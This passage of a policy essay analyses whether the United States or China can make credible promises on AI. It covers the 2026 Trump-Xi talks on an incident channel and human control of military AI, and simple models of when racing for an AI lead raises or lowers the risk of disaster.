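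So far, foreigners have had little say in how the United States manages AI. Developers in India lost access to two Anthropic models overnight because of an American export letter, and Australia learned months afterwards that OpenAI had breached the country's Medicare portal. Foreigners do benefit from American openness, since they at least learned what had happened, but they benefit much less than Americans do.

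### Who can make a believable promise

Foreigners would also benefit if the leading country could make credible promises, for instance not to use AI to attack its rivals. The standard reason to think democracies are better at this comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). A leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down looks weak or incompetent at home, and may lose office. Fearon called this penalty an audience cost. It deters some leaders from bluffing, so the threats that leaders do make are more believable. Fearon suggested that voters can impose higher audience costs than a dictator's subjects can.

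Jessica Weeks challenged this in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008). She argued that audience costs depend on three conditions. The people who could punish the leader must be able to act together, they must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see that punishment is possible. All three can hold when the audience is the senior members of a ruling party. In 1964, two years after Nikita Khrushchev withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba, his colleagues removed him from office.

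Weeks tested the idea on military disputes from the second half of the twentieth century. She looked at how often the target of a threat or military move responded with one of its own, since a target should be less willing to escalate if it believes its opponent is serious. Democracies had no significant advantage over most autocracies. The main exceptions were personal dictatorships, where the leader controls appointments and the secret police and nobody can safely organise against him. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* (2012), Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that many disputes in the usual data contain no explicit threat. They found no democratic advantage in a set of cases where explicit threats were made.

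Before Xi, China looked like a party-run autocracy in which colleagues could punish a leader. It now looks more like a personal dictatorship, because Xi has removed the presidential term limit and purged many of his generals. He should therefore face less punishment at home (lower "audience costs") than his predecessors did for backing down from a threat or breaking a promise. Trump also faces less than most presidents, since he cannot run again.

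Audience costs also work better for threats than for promises of restraint. Voters may dislike a president who backs down before a rival but applaud one who breaks a promise to that rival. Trump, for example, left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with it. He had campaigned against the agreement, and staying in would probably have disappointed his supporters more than leaving did.

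American law does little to make such promises last. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but presidents have ended treaties without another vote. When President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan so that he could recognise Beijing, Senator Barry Goldwater sued him, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979. Later presidents withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002 and from the Paris climate agreement on two occasions.

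Promises about AI have not lasted either. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 government and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major kind of risk except privacy. But Trump revoked one of the most important American documents, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, before the study came out.

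China's government changes hands less often, so its policies can last longer, and it has stayed in the Paris agreement throughout. But nobody can make it keep a promise that has become inconvenient. In its 1984 joint declaration with Britain, it promised that Hong Kong would keep its freedoms and its own courts for fifty years after 1997. In 2017 a foreign ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document with no practical significance, and three years later China imposed the national security law on Hong Kong. In 2015 Xi promised President Obama that China would not steal trade secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking that promise.

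Inspection can make up for a lack of trust. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, then a one-party state, agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side sent inspectors to watch the other, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. AI is harder to inspect because two identical datacentres may be doing very different work, but inspectors could at least count chips and measure electricity use.

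Openness, unlike audience costs, gives the United States an advantage in making credible promises. Chinese officials can read in Axios what worries staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, while American officials have no comparable source on DeepSeek. China can therefore check an American promise more easily than the United States can check a Chinese one. Washington would lose much of this advantage if it moved AI development into a secret government programme.

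### What the two governments wrote down in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Before the first meeting, which was in Beijing, a speaker at CSIS's *Press Briefing* said that many recent meetings between the two countries had left "no document, no paper trail". *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the delegations in Beijing discussed best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups. The delegations also agreed to set up a government dialogue on AI.

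In September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents, and he kept chip export controls out of the talks (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington, after which both governments announced the warning channel and a regular dialogue. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

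Neither government explained what would count as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out this omission in the White House fact sheet, and the Chinese list also lacks a definition. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

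The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and does not mention military AI.

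| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | In the September fact sheet | In the September list |
| Channel for incidents | In the September fact sheet | In the September list |
| Definition of an incident | None published | None published |
| Sharing methods for testing models | In Bessent's prepared remarks, 10 November | Not in the September list or the account of the Shenzhen meeting |
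| Humans in major military decisions | In Bessent's television interview | Not in the account of the Shenzhen meeting |

The military understanding is weaker than the one Xi and Biden reached on nuclear weapons in November 2024. In 2024 the two governments committed to human control in separate statements, not in a signed agreement as Werbach describes. The military understanding, from 2026, covers far more weapons and rests on one minister's description of a private conversation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer studies each target for an hour or that an officer approves a list of a thousand. Because nobody has defined the promise, a leader who broke it would be unlikely to face an audience cost.

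Xi was more eager than Trump to cooperate, at least in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported their disagreement on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had said that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme of control". Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation, though, since the country that is behind gains the most if the one ahead slows down.

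Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thinks talks between the United States and China on AI safety can help even if neither side trusts the other. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he writes that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible now. He proposes that each country make its own AI safer for its own reasons, and that their experts compare methods. A technique that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Experts can also tell from a long technical discussion whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger. Such a discussion doesn't prove that the other side will act, but without any information each government will assume that the other is ignoring safety to win.

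### Whether a lead buys time

People who accept that the United States is the safer steward often conclude that it should get as far ahead as it can. Their best argument, which Aschenbrenner made in 2024, is that a country with a long lead can use some of it to work on safety. Events in 2026 partly support this. OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for eleven days, and Anthropic postponed a training run by about two months. The best Chinese models were behind by more than the length of either delay, so neither was likely to give China the lead. Bessent also argues, according to Lawder, that Beijing is willing to discuss guardrails because the United States is ahead.

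The United States can be far ahead of China while its leading company is only slightly ahead of other American companies. OpenAI's nearest rival is usually Anthropic or Google, and a company a few weeks ahead of them cannot safely pause for six months, however far behind China is. Someone would have to make all the American developers slow down together. No American law allows that, so a longer lead over China could just let them race one another for longer.

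*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to study how a lead affects caution among teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its ability minus its safety level. The team with the most progress wins. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between them, so at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

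Suppose two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *L*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *L* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will hold back only if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *L*, so *s* can be at most *L*/*e*. A leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race.

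With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, so disaster is 70% likely. Doubling the lead to 0.6 cuts the risk to 40%, and so does halving the enmity to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.3. The model's units are arbitrary, so these percentages are not forecasts. But the model gives some support to both sides, because a longer lead and a less hostile rival each allow more caution. A country that doubles its lead by methods that also double its rival's enmity gains no safety.

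Chip controls lengthen the American lead but also anger Beijing. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended them to foreign datacentres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new restrictions would test the improved relations between the two countries. Better protection against the theft of models would also lengthen the lead, but would provoke Beijing less.

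Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that teams take more risks when they know more about their own and one another's abilities. This seems to conflict with Sheehan's hope that mutual awareness will calm the race, but the finding concerns knowledge of abilities, while Sheehan mostly wants the two countries to learn about each other's precautions. Diplomats could share testing methods without revealing how strong their best unreleased models are.

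### Whether there is a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, challenged the argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), finding little evidence that China's government was trying to be first to superintelligence. He argued that American companies and officials were using the supposed race as a reason to avoid regulation, and that talking about it could start the race they feared. Werbach similarly reported that Chinese developers focused less on artificial general intelligence than American ones did, and that Chinese policy treated AI as a means to economic growth. He contrasted this with the Trump administration's AI plan, whose title includes the phrase "Winning the Race".

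A race can continue after the reason for it has gone, as happened in the Second World War. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the German programme was far from building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the project once he learned this, but almost all his colleagues carried on.

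Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is harder to defend in late 2026 than when he made it. Chinese developers now release models only months behind the best American ones, and several openly aim for general intelligence. A government with no plan to race may decide to race after seeing what an unreleased American model can do. But if his claim is still even partly right, the United States would probably keep its lead without rushing.

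Others object that the winner's nationality makes no difference if nobody can control the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* takes a milder position, treating loss of control as a danger the United States and China share and therefore a reason for them to talk.

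Racing could also cause a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a country close to building a dominant AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with spies and hackers and if necessary with attacks on datacentres. They hoped this threat would deter countries from trying to build one. If it didn't, a growing American lead would give China more reason to strike while it still could.

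### When racing pays

A little algebra shows how these arguments combine. Let *a* be the chance of disaster if the better steward leads, and *b* the chance if the other country does. The better steward's chance of leading is *p* if it doesn't race and *q* if it does. Racing also adds *d* to the chance of disaster, whichever country leads, because everyone hurries more.

- Total risk without racing: *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
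- Total risk with racing: *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b* + *d*

Subtracting one from the other shows that racing lowers the total risk only if (*q* − *p*)(*b* − *a*) is greater than *d*. In words, the improvement in the better steward's chances, multiplied by how much safer that steward is, must exceed the extra danger from haste.

In an invented example, disaster is 10% likely under the better steward and 20% likely under the other, and racing raises the better steward's chance of leading from 60% to 80%. The total risk is 14% without racing and 12% plus *d* with it, where *d* is the risk added by haste. Racing therefore reduces the total risk only if *d* is less than 2 percentage points, a small margin given that disaster is half as likely under the better steward. The table shows how the margin changes with the assumptions.

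| Assumption | *a* | *b* | *p* | *q* | Racing pays if *d* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 2 points |
| The other steward is much worse | 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 6 points |
| The stewards are nearly equal | 10% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.4 points |
| The better steward is already likely to lead | 10% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.5 points |
| Nobody can control the AI | 90% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 points |

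Yudkowsky and Soares in effect set *a* and *b* equal, so any extra danger from racing makes it a mistake. Defenders of China's system think *b* is lower than *a* for accidents, which would make an American lead harmful even if racing added no danger. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument implies that *p* is already high and that talk of a race increases *d*. People who fear permanent rule by the Communist Party usually assume a large gap between *a* and *b*, and the evidence on power grabs supports a larger gap than the evidence on accidents does. A Nigerian might reasonably think the gap is smaller than an American would, since neither country's institutions answer to Nigerians.

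Aschenbrenner would object that a long lead makes the better steward safer, so *a* should fall when that country races. If *a* fell from 10% to 7% in the first example, racing would reduce the total risk as long as haste added less than 4.4 points. But racing could also raise *a*, because the better steward's advantage consists largely of courts, inspections and public debate, which take time and which a government in a hurry may skip. If *a* rose by more than 2.5 points, racing would increase the total risk even if *b* stayed the same and *d* was zero.

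Racing also has to be better than the alternatives. In the first example, it can lower the total risk by at most 2 percentage points. An agreement that lowered the risk by 3 points under both countries would achieve more, even if racing itself posed no danger. If there were only an even chance that both sides would keep the agreement, and breaking it left the risk at 14%, the agreement would have to lower the risk by more than 4 points when kept to beat a race that posed no danger. The case for racing therefore depends partly on how believable the two countries' promises are, and in 2026 neither government did much to make its promises easier to check.
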